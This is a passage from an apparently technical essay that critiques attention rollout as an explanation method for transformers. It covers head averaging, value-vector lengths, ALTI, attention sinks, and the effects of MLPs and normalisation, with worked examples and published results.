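Rola also tested individual heads, but on a narrower question. For any attention matrix, κ(½(I + A)) is at most ½(1 + κ(A)). The two are equal only if some pair of tokens has maximally different rows and each token in the pair attends to itself at least as strongly as the other attends to it. Adding the identity matrix then reinforces the difference between their rows instead of cancelling part of it.

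Individual heads met this condition in between 61% of cases (in the image classifier ViT-B/16) and 97% (in RoBERTa-base), where a case is one head in one layer on one input. Random matrices of two common kinds met it only 24–30% of the time. Rola concludes that averaging does not cause the high rates for head-averaged matrices. This seems right, but the averages met the condition more often than the individual heads in all eight pretrained models. In DINOv2-L, the rate was 99.98% for the averages and 91.4% for individual heads.

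This is weak evidence on whether the average is a good summary. The condition applies to each matrix separately, so two heads can both satisfy it while attending to entirely different tokens. It also doesn't depend on W_h. The test removed CLS and separator tokens from the matrices, so it could not capture any head's preference for a separator, which caused the problem in the example above.

### One head at a time

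In an appendix, Abnar and Zuidema describe a variant for studying a single head. It multiplies that head's attention matrix by the ordinary rollout map of the layers below, in which all heads are pooled. They keep the pooling because the model combines the heads' outputs after each attention step, so a head in a later layer can draw on any of them.

The variant therefore treats the selected head as if it drew equally on every earlier head's output. Each row of its result is a weighted average of rows of the pooled map for the layers below. If those rows are nearly identical, as they can be in deep models, the variant produces nearly the same heat map for every head in the layer, however differently the heads attend.

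### Taking the maximum or minimum

Some users replace the mean with the largest or smallest weight that any head gives to each token. Taking the maximum assumes that a high weight from one head is enough to make a token important, while taking the minimum assumes that every head must give it a high weight. In the table above, the maximum leaves the separator as prominent as the mean does, and the minimum removes the token that each head selected.

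Taking the maximum or minimum across heads also changes the attention share λ, because the rows of the resulting matrix no longer sum to one. In the example, the maximum gives weights that add up to 1.94, so adding the identity matrix makes λ equal to 1.94/2.94, or 0.66. The minimum's weights add up to 0.06, so λ is also about 0.06. Rescaling the rows after adding the identity matrix makes them sum to one again, but it doesn't restore the even split between attention and the identity matrix.

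*Source code for osc.viz.rollout*, a public implementation, can combine heads by their mean or maximum and does not rescale the result. With the maximum, a token whose heads attend to many different places has a larger row sum than one whose heads agree, so it passes on more total credit.

Komorowski, Baniecki and Biecek (2023), in *Towards Evaluating Explanations of Vision Transformers for Medical Imaging*, compared all three rules. They applied rollout to a vision transformer that classified chest X-rays with an accuracy of 0.954, and scored the maps on 300 test images for faithfulness, sensitivity and complexity. Faithfulness is the correlation between the scores of removed regions and the model's output. Sensitivity is how much the map changes when the image changes slightly, and complexity reflects how much of the map exceeds a threshold.

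| Rule over heads | Faithfulness | Sensitivity | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.93 |
| Minimum | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.63 |
| Maximum | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.16 |

Komorowski and colleagues chose the maximum because its maps were much simpler and about as faithful. But of the three variants, only the maximum also discards the lowest 99% of attention values after combining the heads, which may be the main reason its maps are simpler.

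The similar faithfulness scores are weak evidence that the rules are equally good. Rollout maps do not depend on the predicted class, so Komorowski and colleagues used the absolute value of each correlation. This gives even correlations scattered around zero a positive average. The mean of 0.11 and standard deviation of 0.09 reported for the average over heads are close to what such scatter would produce. All three versions may be poor explanations of this model.

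### Selecting heads

Averaging works well when it includes only useful heads. *Protein contacts are already in the attention* (2026) combines attention maps from protein models to predict which parts of a protein touch when it folds. It ranks all heads by their accuracy on a few proteins with known structures (ten were enough), then averages the maps of the best heads. It also compares the mean with nine other ways of combining these maps, including the maximum. The mean came first in 8 of 16 comparisons and was within 0.3 percentage points of the best alternative in most of the rest. It also beat the single best head.

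This method does not multiply matrices across layers, so it does not test rollout. It also uses known contacts to select heads, and there is usually no comparable data on which words a language model relied on.

*An Attention Matrix for Every Decision* (2022) selects with a faithfulness score instead. For each prediction, it tries the mean of the heads, their product and each head alone, combined with similar options for the layers and four ways of reading scores off the resulting matrix. A model with 12 layers of 12 heads has 784 such candidates, and the method keeps the one with the highest faithfulness score. This assumes the faithfulness score is reliable on a single input. With so many candidates, the highest score may be partly due to chance.

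Evidence from graph attention networks, which apply attention between neighbouring nodes of a graph, is mixed. *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks* (2024) found that attention-based attributions mostly became less faithful as the number of heads rose from one to eight, which one would expect if averaging loses information. But in a three-layer model with four heads per layer, using a single head from each layer made little difference, whichever head it was, so the heads in that model seem to have been largely interchangeable.

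### Weighting heads by their strongest attention

A softer approach keeps all the heads but weights them by estimated relevance. In *Training-Free Open-Ended Object Detection and Segmentation via Attention as Prompts*, Lin, Wang and Tang (2024) calculate each head's weight by taking the largest attention value in each row of its matrix and averaging these maxima over the rows. A head that concentrates its attention therefore counts for more than one that spreads it out. They used the resulting maps to guide a separate segmentation model to objects in driving scenes. Weighting the heads raised average recall, a measure of how many objects the system finds, from 8.5 to 10.1.

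But concentration is a doubtful sign of relevance. A head that sends 0.96 of every token's attention to a separator is as concentrated as one that picks out the right word. If all rows had the same maxima as in the two-head example, both heads would get the same weight, and "key" and the separator would again get equal credit.

In *Decomposed Attention Fusion in MLLMs for Training-Free Video Reasoning Segmentation*, Han, Hyun and colleagues (2025) change the signal used to weight heads to suit models that process both images and text. For each head, they take each row's maximum attention over the visual tokens only, average these maxima over the rows, and scale the results so that the layer's highest-weighted head gets a weight of 1. If "key" and "cabinets" were image patches and the separator a text token, head 1 would get a weight of 1 and head 2 about 0.02. The weighted average would then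 be 0.94, 0.02 and 0.04, close to head 1's attention. This is an improvement if head 2 does little, but what head 2 copies from the separator may matter, in which case giving it so little weight is a mistake.

Han and colleagues compared the three versions using Qwen2.5-VL-7B on two video benchmarks, in which the system has to outline an object a text refers to. The scores combine how much the outlined region overlaps the correct one and how accurate its boundary is.

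| Weighting of heads | Ref-DAVIS | ReasonVOS |
|---|---|---|
| Equal (standard rollout) | 68.4 | 56.8 |
| By maximum over all tokens | 72.9 | 60.9 |
| By maximum over visual tokens | 75.2 | 63.9 |

The gain of about seven points on both benchmarks is the clearest evidence here that equal weights are a poor choice for some purposes. But the scores measure how well the maps help locate an object, after further processing and a separate segmentation model. A map could score well even if the language model relied on something else in the video for its answer.

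The weights may also help by reducing attention's share relative to the identity matrix, regardless of which heads they favor. In Lin, Wang and Tang's formula, every head weight is at most one, and the weighted average is not rescaled before the identity matrix is added. If the head weights average 0.25, the attention share λ falls from 0.5 to 0.2, which is much closer to the shares that Kobayashi and colleagues measured in BERT. Han and colleagues' weights could have a similar effect unless the code rescales the rows. To separate this effect from the choice of heads, a comparison would have to vary the head weights while holding λ fixed.

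## Leaving out the value vectors

Even with better head weights, rollout still assumes that a head's attention weight on a token shows how much the head copies from it. For each token j, head h adds the vector A_h(i,j) f_h(x_j) to token i, where f_h(x_j) is token j's value vector after the output projection (W_h x_j in the earlier formula, plus a constant bias). Rollout keeps the first factor and drops the second, so it counts a large weight in full even when f_h(x_j) is close to zero and the head adds almost nothing from token j.

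Suppose a head gives the separator a weight of 0.8 and "key" a weight of 0.2. If the separator's transformed vector has length 0.1 and that of "key" has length 1, the separator contributes a vector of length 0.08 and "key" contributes one of length 0.2. The contribution from "key" is two and a half times as long, even though its attention weight is a quarter of the separator's.

The head's total output is also small. A sum of vectors can't be longer than their lengths added together, so this output has a length of at most 0.28. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) uses this inequality to argue that attending to short value vectors is nearly a no-op, meaning that it barely changes the token's vector. Heads need a way to do this because their attention weights must sum to one even when there is nothing useful to copy.

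Replacing the weights with lengths and rescaling the row to sum to one would fix the split between "key" and the separator, but rollout would still count the head as fully active. Capturing the no-op also requires comparing the lengths with that of the residual vector, as in the mixing ratio described earlier.

### Separator tokens in BERT

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) proposed the length of A_h(i,j) f_h(x_j) as a measure in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, a year before the same group published its mixing ratios. One puzzle they addressed came from Clark and colleagues (2019), who found that BERT's heads gave separators very large attention weights, yet changing those weights did not affect the model's predictions of masked words.

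Kobayashi and colleagues ran BERT-base on 992 pairs of consecutive Wikipedia paragraphs, averaging 122 tokens per pair, and recorded the weights and vector lengths in all 144 heads. CLS, separators and punctuation received high attention weights but generally contributed little when measured by the length of what the heads copied from them. The table gives the rank correlation between a token's attention weight and the length of its transformed vector.

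| Token | Correlation of weight and length |
|---|---|
| Separator | −0.69 |
| CLS | −0.34 |
| Commas and periods | −0.25 |
| All others | −0.06 |

A separator's vector therefore tends to be shortest where it receives the most attention, so the short vector largely cancels the high attention weight. This supports Clark and colleagues' guess that heads attend to separators as a no-op.

Rarer words also had longer vectors, with a rank correlation of 0.75 between frequency rank and vector length. The correlation between frequency rank and attention weight was only 0.06. Without special tokens and punctuation, the correlations were 0.69 for vector length and 0.28 for attention weight. BERT seems to reduce the influence of common words mainly through their shorter vectors, which an attention map can't show.

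Kobayashi and colleagues tested weights and contributions on a translation model, using a reference alignment as the answer key. For each word of an English translation, they picked the German word with the largest weight or the largest contribution. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% for weights and 25.0% for contributions, averaged over five training runs. GIZA++, a program built for word alignment, had an error rate of 21.0%. The researchers added up the heads' vectors before taking the length, so part of the gain may come from combining the heads properly. The test also covered one layer at a time rather than a product of layers.

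The measure handles the bias inside f_h arbitrarily. The bias adds the same vector whatever the attention weights are, but Kobayashi and colleagues' formula divides it among the tokens in proportion to their weights. A separator's vector could be short because W_h x_j nearly cancels the bias, in which case measuring W_h x_j alone would give a different result.

### Opposing and cancelling contributions

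A vector and its opposite have the same length, but they cancel when the contributions to a token are added. In the following two-dimensional example, token 1's new vector is (2, 0), the sum of its own part (the residual connection and its attention to itself) and contributions from three other tokens.

| Source | Contribution | Share by length | Signed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | (3, 0) | 0.375 | 1.5 |
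| Token 2 | (−1, 0) | 0.125 | −0.5 |
| Token 3 | (0, 2) | 0.25 | 0 |
| Token 4 | (0, −2) | 0.25 | 0 |

Token 2 cancels a third of token 1's contribution, and tokens 3 and 4 cancel each other completely. Measuring by vector length gives tokens 3 and 4 half the credit, even though together they add nothing to the result. Rollout couldn't reproduce the signed shares even with perfect weights, because its shares must be non-negative and sum to one.

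The signed shares follow a definition by Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, who apply it to the output of attention without the residual connection. They project each contribution onto the output vector o_i:

c(i,j) = A(i,j) × (‖f(x_j)‖ / ‖o_i‖) × cos(o_i, f(x_j))

The cosine is 1 if the two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The shares sum to one, but any one of them can be negative or larger than one. With several heads, the projection is onto their combined output, so a head whose output points against the combined output gets negative shares too.

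Whether tokens 3 and 4 should get zero credit depends on what the map is meant to measure. Deleting token 3's contribution and holding the rest fixed moves the result from (2, 0) to (2, −2), a distance of 2, which is the length of the deleted vector. A contribution's length therefore measures the effect of deleting it alone, while its signed share measures how much it adds along the direction of the final vector. When contributions cancel, a heat map with one number per token can't show both measures.

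### Scoring contributions by their distance to the output

The rival method that Ferrando and colleagues tested against rollout also takes direction into account. They call it ALTI, for Aggregation of Layer-wise Token-to-token Interactions. It starts from the exact split behind the mixing ratio, where y_i is the vector of token i after the attention block and T_i(x_j) is the part that comes from token j. These parts include all heads, the normalisation and, for j = i, the residual connection. ALTI scores each part by its distance to the output:

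d(i,j) = ‖y_i − T_i(x_j)‖₁

c(i,j) = max(0, ‖y_i‖₁ − d(i,j)) / Σ_k max(0, ‖y_i‖₁ − d(i,k))

Here ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. Ferrando and colleagues prefer it to the ordinary Euclidean length because a few dimensions in these models take very large values, which squaring would magnify.

A part scores above zero only if it is closer to the output than the zero vector is. Each row of scores is non-negative and sums to one, so the score matrix can replace the rollout factor ½(I + A) without changing the multiplication across layers. It needs no added identity matrix, because T_i(x_i) already contains the residual connection.

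In the example above, the output has length 2 and token 1's part is at a distance of 1 from it, so token 1's score before rescaling is 1. Token 2 is at a distance of 3 and tokens 3 and 4 are at a distance of 4, so all three score zero. Token 1 therefore gets all the credit under ALTI. This is a sensible way to handle the cancellation, but the scores don't show that token 2 removed something.

The formula also penalises a part for being longer than the output. If token 2 contributed (−2, 0) instead, the output would be (1, 0). Token 1's own part would be at a distance of 2 from the output, farther than the zero vector, and the other three parts would be farther still. All the scores would be zero, so normalising them would mean dividing by zero. This is probably rare in BERT, where the low mixing ratios suggest that a token's own part usually makes up most of the output.

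In the published tests, ALTI did much better than rollout. The table gives comprehensiveness scores for BERT, where higher is better. Yelp and IMDB, like SST-2, are collections of reviews that the model classifies as positive or negative.

| Method | SST-2 | Yelp | IMDB | Verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.074 | 0.076 | 0.090 | 0.108 |
| Parts scored by length | 0.134 | 0.082 | 0.148 | 0.273 |
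| ALTI with ordinary distance | 0.300 | 0.212 | 0.286 | 0.374 |
| ALTI | 0.317 | 0.255 | 0.308 | 0.372 |

All four methods multiply their matrices across layers. Another comparison in the same paper gives 0.221 for ALTI on Yelp. The gain from rollout to lengths can't be credited to the value vectors alone, because that step also measures the residual connection's share, combines the heads as vectors and includes normalisation. GlobEnc, a related method that multiplies lengths and includes a second normalisation, reached 0.174 on SST-2.

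The next step is more informative because it changes only the scoring rule, from the length of each part to its distance from the output. This change improved comprehensiveness in all 12 combinations of three models and four datasets. On BERT, it helped more than the first step on every dataset except verb agreement. Direction therefore seems to matter at least as much as length, although ALTI's way of measuring it is hard to justify from first principles.

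ALTI's rankings were also more consistent than those of the gradient-based scores across ten BERT models trained from different random seeds. This consistency is weaker evidence, since a method that always highlighted the first few words would be perfectly consistent. Like rollout, ALTI reduces each contribution to a single number before moving to the next layer, whereas some later methods carry the vectors through all the layers.

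### Value vectors at attention sinks

In decoder language models, the first token often plays the part that the separator plays in BERT. It is the most common attention sink, a token that receives a large share of attention from many others, often whatever its content. Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention*, compared its value vectors with those of other tokens in five Llama, Gemma and Mistral models. The median ratio of the first token's length to a typical length in the same head was between 0.05 and 0.30. By this measure, raw attention exaggerates the sink by a factor of roughly 3 to 20 relative to an ordinary token. (The lengths are from before the output projection, which could change the ratio.)

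Such a sink can control the strength of a head's output. If its value vector is zero, the output is the weighted average of the other tokens' value vectors, multiplied by one minus the sink's attention weight. Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*. They test it by setting the first token's value vector to zero in two Qwen3 models, either in every head or only in heads where the first token receives more than 0.75 of the attention on average.

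| Score | Unchanged | Zero in strong-sink heads | Zero in all heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, average of nine benchmarks | 70.36 | 70.38 | 64.10 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 75.42 | 75.46 | 50.27 |
| Qwen3-14B, average of nine benchmarks | 66.91 | 67.09 | 65.90 |
| Qwen3-14B, MMLU | 79.05 | 79.05 | 74.67 |

Zeroing the first token's value vectors in all heads lowered the smaller model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, by 25 points, though Fu and colleagues describe the loss as negligible. These vectors seem to be dispensable in the heads with the strongest sinks but important in some other heads. Deleting the sink's column from every attention matrix to repair rollout would discard real contributions.

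A short value vector can also matter if its weight is large enough. Mudarisov and colleagues recorded which token had the largest product of weight and value length at each position. In about 60% of the heads in Llama-3.2-1B and 51% of those in Gemma-7B, the sink had the largest product more often than any other token.

For example, suppose the sink has a weight of 0.9 and a value vector of length 0.1, while 100 other tokens each have a weight of 0.001 and a value vector of length 1. The sink contributes a vector of length 0.09. The other tokens' contributions would add up to a vector of length 0.1 if they all pointed the same way, but in the Llama and Mistral models the median cosine between two such vectors is about 0.1. If every pair had that cosine, the sum would have a length of only 0.033. The sink would then contribute almost three times as much as all the other tokens together, even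 though the head's overall output is small.

The sink's value vector also tends to point away from those of other tokens, with a median cosine between −0.1 and −0.2 in all five models. This slight opposition adds up across tokens. In the same example, a cosine of −0.15 with each of the 100 tokens implies a cosine of about −0.45 with their sum. Cunningham and Muça Cirone therefore describe sinks as suppressing what other tokens contribute, as well as absorbing spare attention. Rollout would show this suppression as positive credit for the first token.

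Work on models that combine text with other media also suggests that sinks have a function. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) finds that the sinks' value vectors are short but structured. Since most tokens attend to the sink, its value vector acts like a bias shared across positions. Rotating the heads' outputs towards this vector improved performance.

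Not all sinks have short value vectors in every layer. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a sink with a long value vector can dominate the attention output at many positions. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) found tokens in DeepSeek-14B that behave normally up to layer 22 and then become sinks; their value vectors shorten only at that point. A correction for value length therefore has to use lengths measured in each layer.

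Some newer models avoid the first-token problem but create another for rollout. As Fu and colleagues explain, GPT-OSS includes a learned sink term in the attention calculation that has no value vector, so the weights on actual tokens sum to less than one. Rescaling them to make the matrix row-stochastic would erase the information about how active the head is. Qwen3-Next multiplies each head's output by a separate gate that doesn't appear in the attention matrix, so a head that is almost switched off can still have an attention pattern that looks informative.

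### When attention weights are enough

The usual defence of using attention weights alone is that value vectors within a head have similar lengths. If the lengths were equal, ranking tokens by attention weight would give the same order as ranking them by the length of their weighted value vectors.

For ordinary tokens, the transformed value vectors are often roughly equal in length. In BERT-base, the standard deviation of their lengths was 22% of the mean, averaged over heads. A token whose vector is one standard deviation longer than the mean contributes as much as a token whose vector is one standard deviation shorter and that gets 1.56 times the attention. Large differences in attention would usually outweigh this variation, but small ones might not. In the most uniform head, the standard deviation was 12% of the mean, while in the least uniform one, the longest vector was 13 times as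 long as the shortest. For the newer Llama, Gemma and Mistral models, Mudarisov and colleagues found that, excluding the first token, the lengths within a head varied little enough to treat as constant in their theory.

Length still seems to add useful information about ordinary tokens. Cunningham and Muça Cirone set the value vectors of selected tokens to zero in four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, and measured the change in perplexity, which rises when a model predicts text less well. Their main tests left the sinks unchanged. Raw attention predicted the effects of zeroing worst, weights multiplied by length did better, and the absolute value of the signed share did best.

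This test favors the signed share because it deletes the same vectors that the signed share measures. The ranking also appears to pool all the heads in a layer, so some of the benefit from length may come from differences between heads, not between tokens. Differences between heads are a problem for rollout too, since similar lengths within each head don't justify averaging heads whose vectors differ in scale. Similar lengths also don't show whether contributions cancel.

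The defence is a fair approximation for most tokens in most heads. The main exceptions are separators and sinks, which receive most of the attention in many heads, so how often the defence holds depends on whether one counts tokens or attention weight.

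## Leaving out the MLP and normalisation layers

Rollout also skips the parts of a layer that act on one token at a time. The usual argument is that MLPs and normalisation layers don't move information between tokens. If a token's vector contains nothing from "key" before the MLP, it contains nothing from "key" afterwards, so the MLP can't create a path that is missing from the attention matrices.

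MLP and normalisation layers process each token separately, so they can't move information between tokens. This justifies leaving them out only for the zeros in a rollout map. In a decoder, the causal mask sets the entries for all later tokens to zero, and those zeros are correct whatever the MLPs do. In an encoder such as BERT, every attention weight between tokens is above zero, so the map has no zeros and the argument doesn't show that any of its values are correct.

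An MLP can still change how much of a token's vector comes from each source. MLPs hold about two thirds of a layer's parameters in models such as BERT and GPT (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2023, *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps*), so they have plenty of capacity to do this.

### How an MLP removes a contribution

An MLP's first weight matrix produces one number for each hidden unit, and a nonlinear function acts on each number separately. The simplest such function, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

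Suppose attention has given a token's vector two parts, one from "key" and one from "cabinets". The MLP has a single hidden unit, which applies ReLU to the vector's second entry and subtracts the result from that entry.

| | Part from "key" | Part from "cabinets" | Before the MLP | After the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First case | (2, 0) | (0, 1) | (2, 1) | (2, 0) |
| Second case | (2, 0) | (0, −1) | (2, −1) | (2, −1) |

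In the first case, the MLP removes the contribution from "cabinets" and keeps the one from "key". In the second, the unit's input is negative, so the MLP does nothing and both contributions remain. With other output weights, the same unit could double the contribution from "cabinets" or move it to a different entry.

If the attention weights are the same in both cases, so is the rollout map. Measuring the copied vectors doesn't distinguish the two cases either. ALTI, which stops at the attention block, gives "key" two thirds of the credit and "cabinets" one third in both.

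### Dividing a hidden unit's output among its sources

The split is easy in this example because the unit receives input from only one source. Usually several tokens contribute to a unit's input, and the nonlinear function acts on their sum. Suppose one token contributes 3 and another −2. The sum is 1, so ReLU outputs 1. Applying ReLU to each part separately would give 3 and 0, which add up to 3 instead of 1.

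Several rules do give parts with the right total:

| Rule | First token | Second token |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the inputs | 3 | −2 |
| Shapley value | 2 | −1 |
| Subtract the smallest input, then in proportion | 1 | 0 |
| Softmax (in proportion to the exponentials of the inputs) | 0.993 | 0.007 |

The arithmetic alone gives no reason to prefer one of these. The rules can also disagree about whether the tokens get any credit at all. If the second token contributes −4, the unit's output is zero, and every rule except the Shapley value gives both tokens zero, even though removing the second token's input would raise the output to 3. The Shapley value gives the first token 1.5 and the second −1.5.

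The choice of rule matters. *DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) splits every vector in a decoder into one part per input token and carries the parts through all the layers, with the attention weights and hidden-unit outputs fixed at their actual values. It compares three rules for the MLPs of Llama-2-7B on prompts that ask for a known fact. Removing the 10% of tokens that the method ranked highest changed the probability of the correct answer by 80.8% with softmax, 64.8% with the rule that subtracts the smallest input, and 59.4% with a linear split, which appears to be the proportional rule. The parts add up to the model's actual vectors under all three rules, so an exact decomposition can still be a poor explanation.

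Softmax did best, but it can assign most of a hidden unit's output to tokens that had no effect on it. If one token out of 100 gives the unit an input of 3 and the other 99 give it nothing, softmax assigns that token only 17% of the output and divides the other 83% among the rest. Each of those gets less than 1%, so the right token still ranks first, and the removal test only uses the ranking. I would trust these scores more as a ranking than as proportions.

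### Normalisation after and before the block

Normalisation is easier to split. In BERT, it comes after the residual connection and acts on the sum of the residual and the attention update. If that sum is z, made up of parts z_j, Kobayashi and colleagues showed in 2021 that

LN(z) = Σ_j γ ⊙ (z_j − m(z_j)) / s(z) + β

Here m is the mean of a vector's entries, s is their standard deviation, γ and β are the learned scale and shift, and ⊙ is entry-by-entry multiplication. The split is exact, but s(z) depends on all the parts together.

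Dividing every part by the same standard deviation can't change their proportions here, but the learned scales can. Suppose the residual part is (3, −3, 0, 0) and the attention part is (0, 0, 1, −1). Attention's share by length is 0.25, both before and after the division. If the learned scales are 0.5 for the first two entries and 2 for the last two, attention's share rises to 0.57.

In trained models the shift is in the opposite direction. Including the first normalisation lowered BERT-base's average mixing ratio from 22.3% to 18.8% (see the earlier table). Since the divisor cancels out of the ratio, the drop must come from the learned scales and the subtraction of the mean.

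The divisor does matter when someone removes a part. Removing the residual in the example lowers the standard deviation from 2.24 to 0.71, so the same attention update is about three times as large after normalisation. A split that holds the divisor fixed doesn't predict this increase.

In most recent decoders, which normalise before the block, only the attention update uses normalised vectors:

x_i′ = x_i + Σ_h Σ_j A_h(i,j) W_h LN(x_j)

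When normalisation comes before the attention block, its division directly affects the balance between the attention update and the residual vector. Suppose the two are equally long, and then all the token vectors double in length. Normalisation cancels the doubling for attention, so the update stays the same while the residual doubles. The attention share λ, measured as a ratio of lengths, drops from one half to one third. With normalisation after the block and fixed attention weights, the update would double too and λ would stay the same.

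If vectors grow as layers add to them, that growth could help explain why attention's share falls with depth in most of the decoders that Herasimchyk and colleagues measured. It can't be the whole explanation, because the share also falls in BERT and RoBERTa, which normalise after the block.

Normalising before the block helps interpretation because the final vector, before a last normalisation, is the sum of the input vector and the outputs of all the heads and MLPs. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) and *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) both build on this sum, which lets researchers measure how far each component pushes the model towards a particular next word. Rollout leaves out the MLP terms, and putting them back still requires a rule for tracing each MLP's output to the input tokens.

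### Adding the components one at a time

*GlobEnc* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2022) tested how much each part of an encoder layer improves a rollout map. Its method measures contributions by vector length and includes the two residual connections and the normalisations after attention and after the MLP. It then multiplies the resulting matrices across layers, as rollout does.

It leaves out the MLP's output because the nonlinear function can't be split simply among the sources. The MLP still affects the standard deviation that the second normalisation divides by, but every source is divided by the same value, so this can't change their proportions.

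The experiments used BERT-base, fine-tuned to classify sentiment (SST-2), judge whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI), and detect hate speech (HateXplain). The reference scores came from multiplying gradients by each token's input vector. The table gives the average rank correlation between these reference scores and each version's scores for the CLS token.

| What the layer matrix includes | SST-2 | MNLI | HateXplain |
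|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | −0.11 | −0.06 | 0.12 |
| Weights, residual fixed at ½ (standard rollout) | −0.24 | −0.05 | 0.13 |
| Weights, measured mixing ratio | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Vector lengths | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Lengths, residual fixed at ½ | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Lengths, actual residual | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| The same, with the first normalisation | −0.21 | −0.06 | 0.08 |
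| The same, with both normalisations (GlobEnc) | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

Adding only the first normalisation makes the map useless by this measure, but adding the second as well makes it better than it was with neither. The same thing happened on all three tasks with BERT-large and with ELECTRA, another encoder. Multiplying across layers doesn't seem to cause the drop, because the version with only the first normalisation also agreed much less with a gradient-based map of single layers.

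Modarressi and colleagues traced the problem to the learned scales. Each of a layer's two normalisations has a few dimensions with extreme scales, and across layers the extreme values in one are strongly negatively correlated with those in the other. They speculate that the effects partly cancel. For example, if the first normalisation multiplies a dimension by 10 and the second multiplies it by 0.1, the dimension returns to its original size, but a map computed between them would mostly measure that dimension.

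Leaving out both normalisations does fairly little harm to rollout. On BERT-base, it lowers the correlation by only 0.03 to 0.06, far less than the errors from ignoring the value vectors and fixing the residual at one half. The mixing ratio of 18.8% is somewhat doubtful, however, because it includes only the first normalisation. The 22.3% calculated without normalisation may be safer to use.

The warning about including only one normalisation may not apply to every scoring rule. ALTI also includes only the first, yet it clearly beat GlobEnc in the comprehensiveness test on SST-2. It uses absolute values instead of squares, which may make it less sensitive to the extreme dimensions. However, the two papers used different tests, and gradient scores are only one possible reference.

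### How far the MLP changes the map of a layer

GlobEnc leaves out the MLP, so its results don't show what the MLP would add. Kobayashi and colleagues measured this in 2023 by splitting the MLP's output with integrated gradients, a method that moves a function's input in a straight line from zero to its actual value and adds up each source's effect along the way. Because a hidden unit acts on the sum of its inputs, every source has the same gradient at each step, so the method divides the unit's output in proportion to what each source contributes to that sum.

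In each layer, they drew one map before each component and one after it, using the lengths of the resulting vectors. The change is one minus the rank correlation between all the entries of the two maps, so 0 means the entries kept the same order. They studied 11 versions of BERT and RoBERTa, which normalise after each block, and small versions of the decoders GPT-2 and OPT, which normalise before it. The table gives averages over layers on Wikipedia texts.

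| Component | BERT-base | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| MLP | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Normalisation | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| MLP, ignoring 1% of dimensions | 0.09 | 0.02 |

The MLP's effect is concentrated mainly in the third and ninth to eleventh layers of BERT-base and the early layers of GPT-2. Some of the changes make linguistic sense. In BERT's first layer, the MLP strengthens the link between "soap" and "opera". In the last layer, given "Tokyo is the capital of" and a masked word, it strengthens the contribution of "Tokyo" to the masked position. A reader of the heat map would presumably want to see links like these. How often two words occur together in text explains very little of the pattern of changes.

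However, the rest of the layer undoes much of the change. In most layers, the vector that bypasses the MLP through the residual connection is more than twice as long as the MLP's output. The next normalisation shrinks the dimensions in which that output is largest. Leaving out the 1% of dimensions with the smallest learned scales, as in the last row of the table, removes most of the MLP's effect. So the 0.21 for BERT-base probably overstates the error from omitting an MLP, and some of that figure may reflect how sensitive vector lengths are to a few extreme dimensions.

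The choice of splitting rule made little difference to these averages. On ten short sentences and a two-layer BERT, the Shapley value and integrated gradients gave similar results, though for a 15-token input the Shapley value took over 15 minutes and integrated gradients less than a second. This is compatible with the large differences between rules in DePass, because DePass tested whether the highest-ranked tokens were the right ones after a full pass through a much larger model.

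Kobayashi and colleagues looked at one layer at a time, so their results don't show how the errors build up when rollout multiplies 12 layers or more. To check one step of this build-up, *LIG* (2026) uses integrated gradients to measure the contributions through attention and through the MLP separately, multiplies them, and compares the product with a direct measurement across the whole layer.

### Larger decoder models

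The computation behind the 2023 maps would take a lot of compute for models with billions of parameters, so there are no equivalent averages for current language models. Hong and colleagues' method, DePass, does run on such models. On Llama-2-13B, removing the tokens ranked highest by DePass lowered the probability of the correct answer much more than removing those ranked highest by rollout. When they instead kept only the highest-ranked tokens, all the methods did about equally well, with attention-based ones slightly ahead.

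In one of their examples, the prompt is "The capital of France is". Rollout gives 0.35 to the marker that opens the text and 0.13 to each of the five words. When explaining the answer "Paris", DePass gives 0.52 to "capital" and 0.30 to "France". For the continuation "known", DePass's score for "France" drops to 0.14, while rollout's scores stay the same.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the MLP, because DePass also includes the value vectors, the actual residual connection and the step from the final vector to the predicted word. Any of these could account for much of the improvement. Hong and colleagues varied the rule for splitting the MLP's output but did not test a version without the MLP. That test would show how much rollout loses by leaving the MLP out.

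Pramanik and Bastian (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, go further and argue that linear approximations are inadequate for decoders. They add second derivatives, which capture how the effect of one token depends on another, and report better faithfulness than existing methods. Second derivatives would not help with the ReLU unit that receives 3 and −4, because its output is constant near that input. They can help with the smooth functions in most current MLPs, but they describe only the effects of small changes to the input, and removing a token is a large change.

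## Why the rows of a deep rollout map become alike

Each layer of rollout replaces every row of the map with a weighted average of all the rows. In the recursion R_l = ½(I + A_l) R_(l−1), the weights for token i's new row are row i of the rollout factor ½(I + A_l). The new rows can't lie further apart than the old ones, and they usually lie closer together. After many layers, every token tends to have nearly the same row, and so nearly the same heat map.

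Multiplying row-stochastic matrices makes the rows of a deep rollout map become alike, whatever the model does with its input. How quickly they do so depends on the attention matrices and on the weight that rollout gives to the identity matrix.

### Measuring the difference between rows

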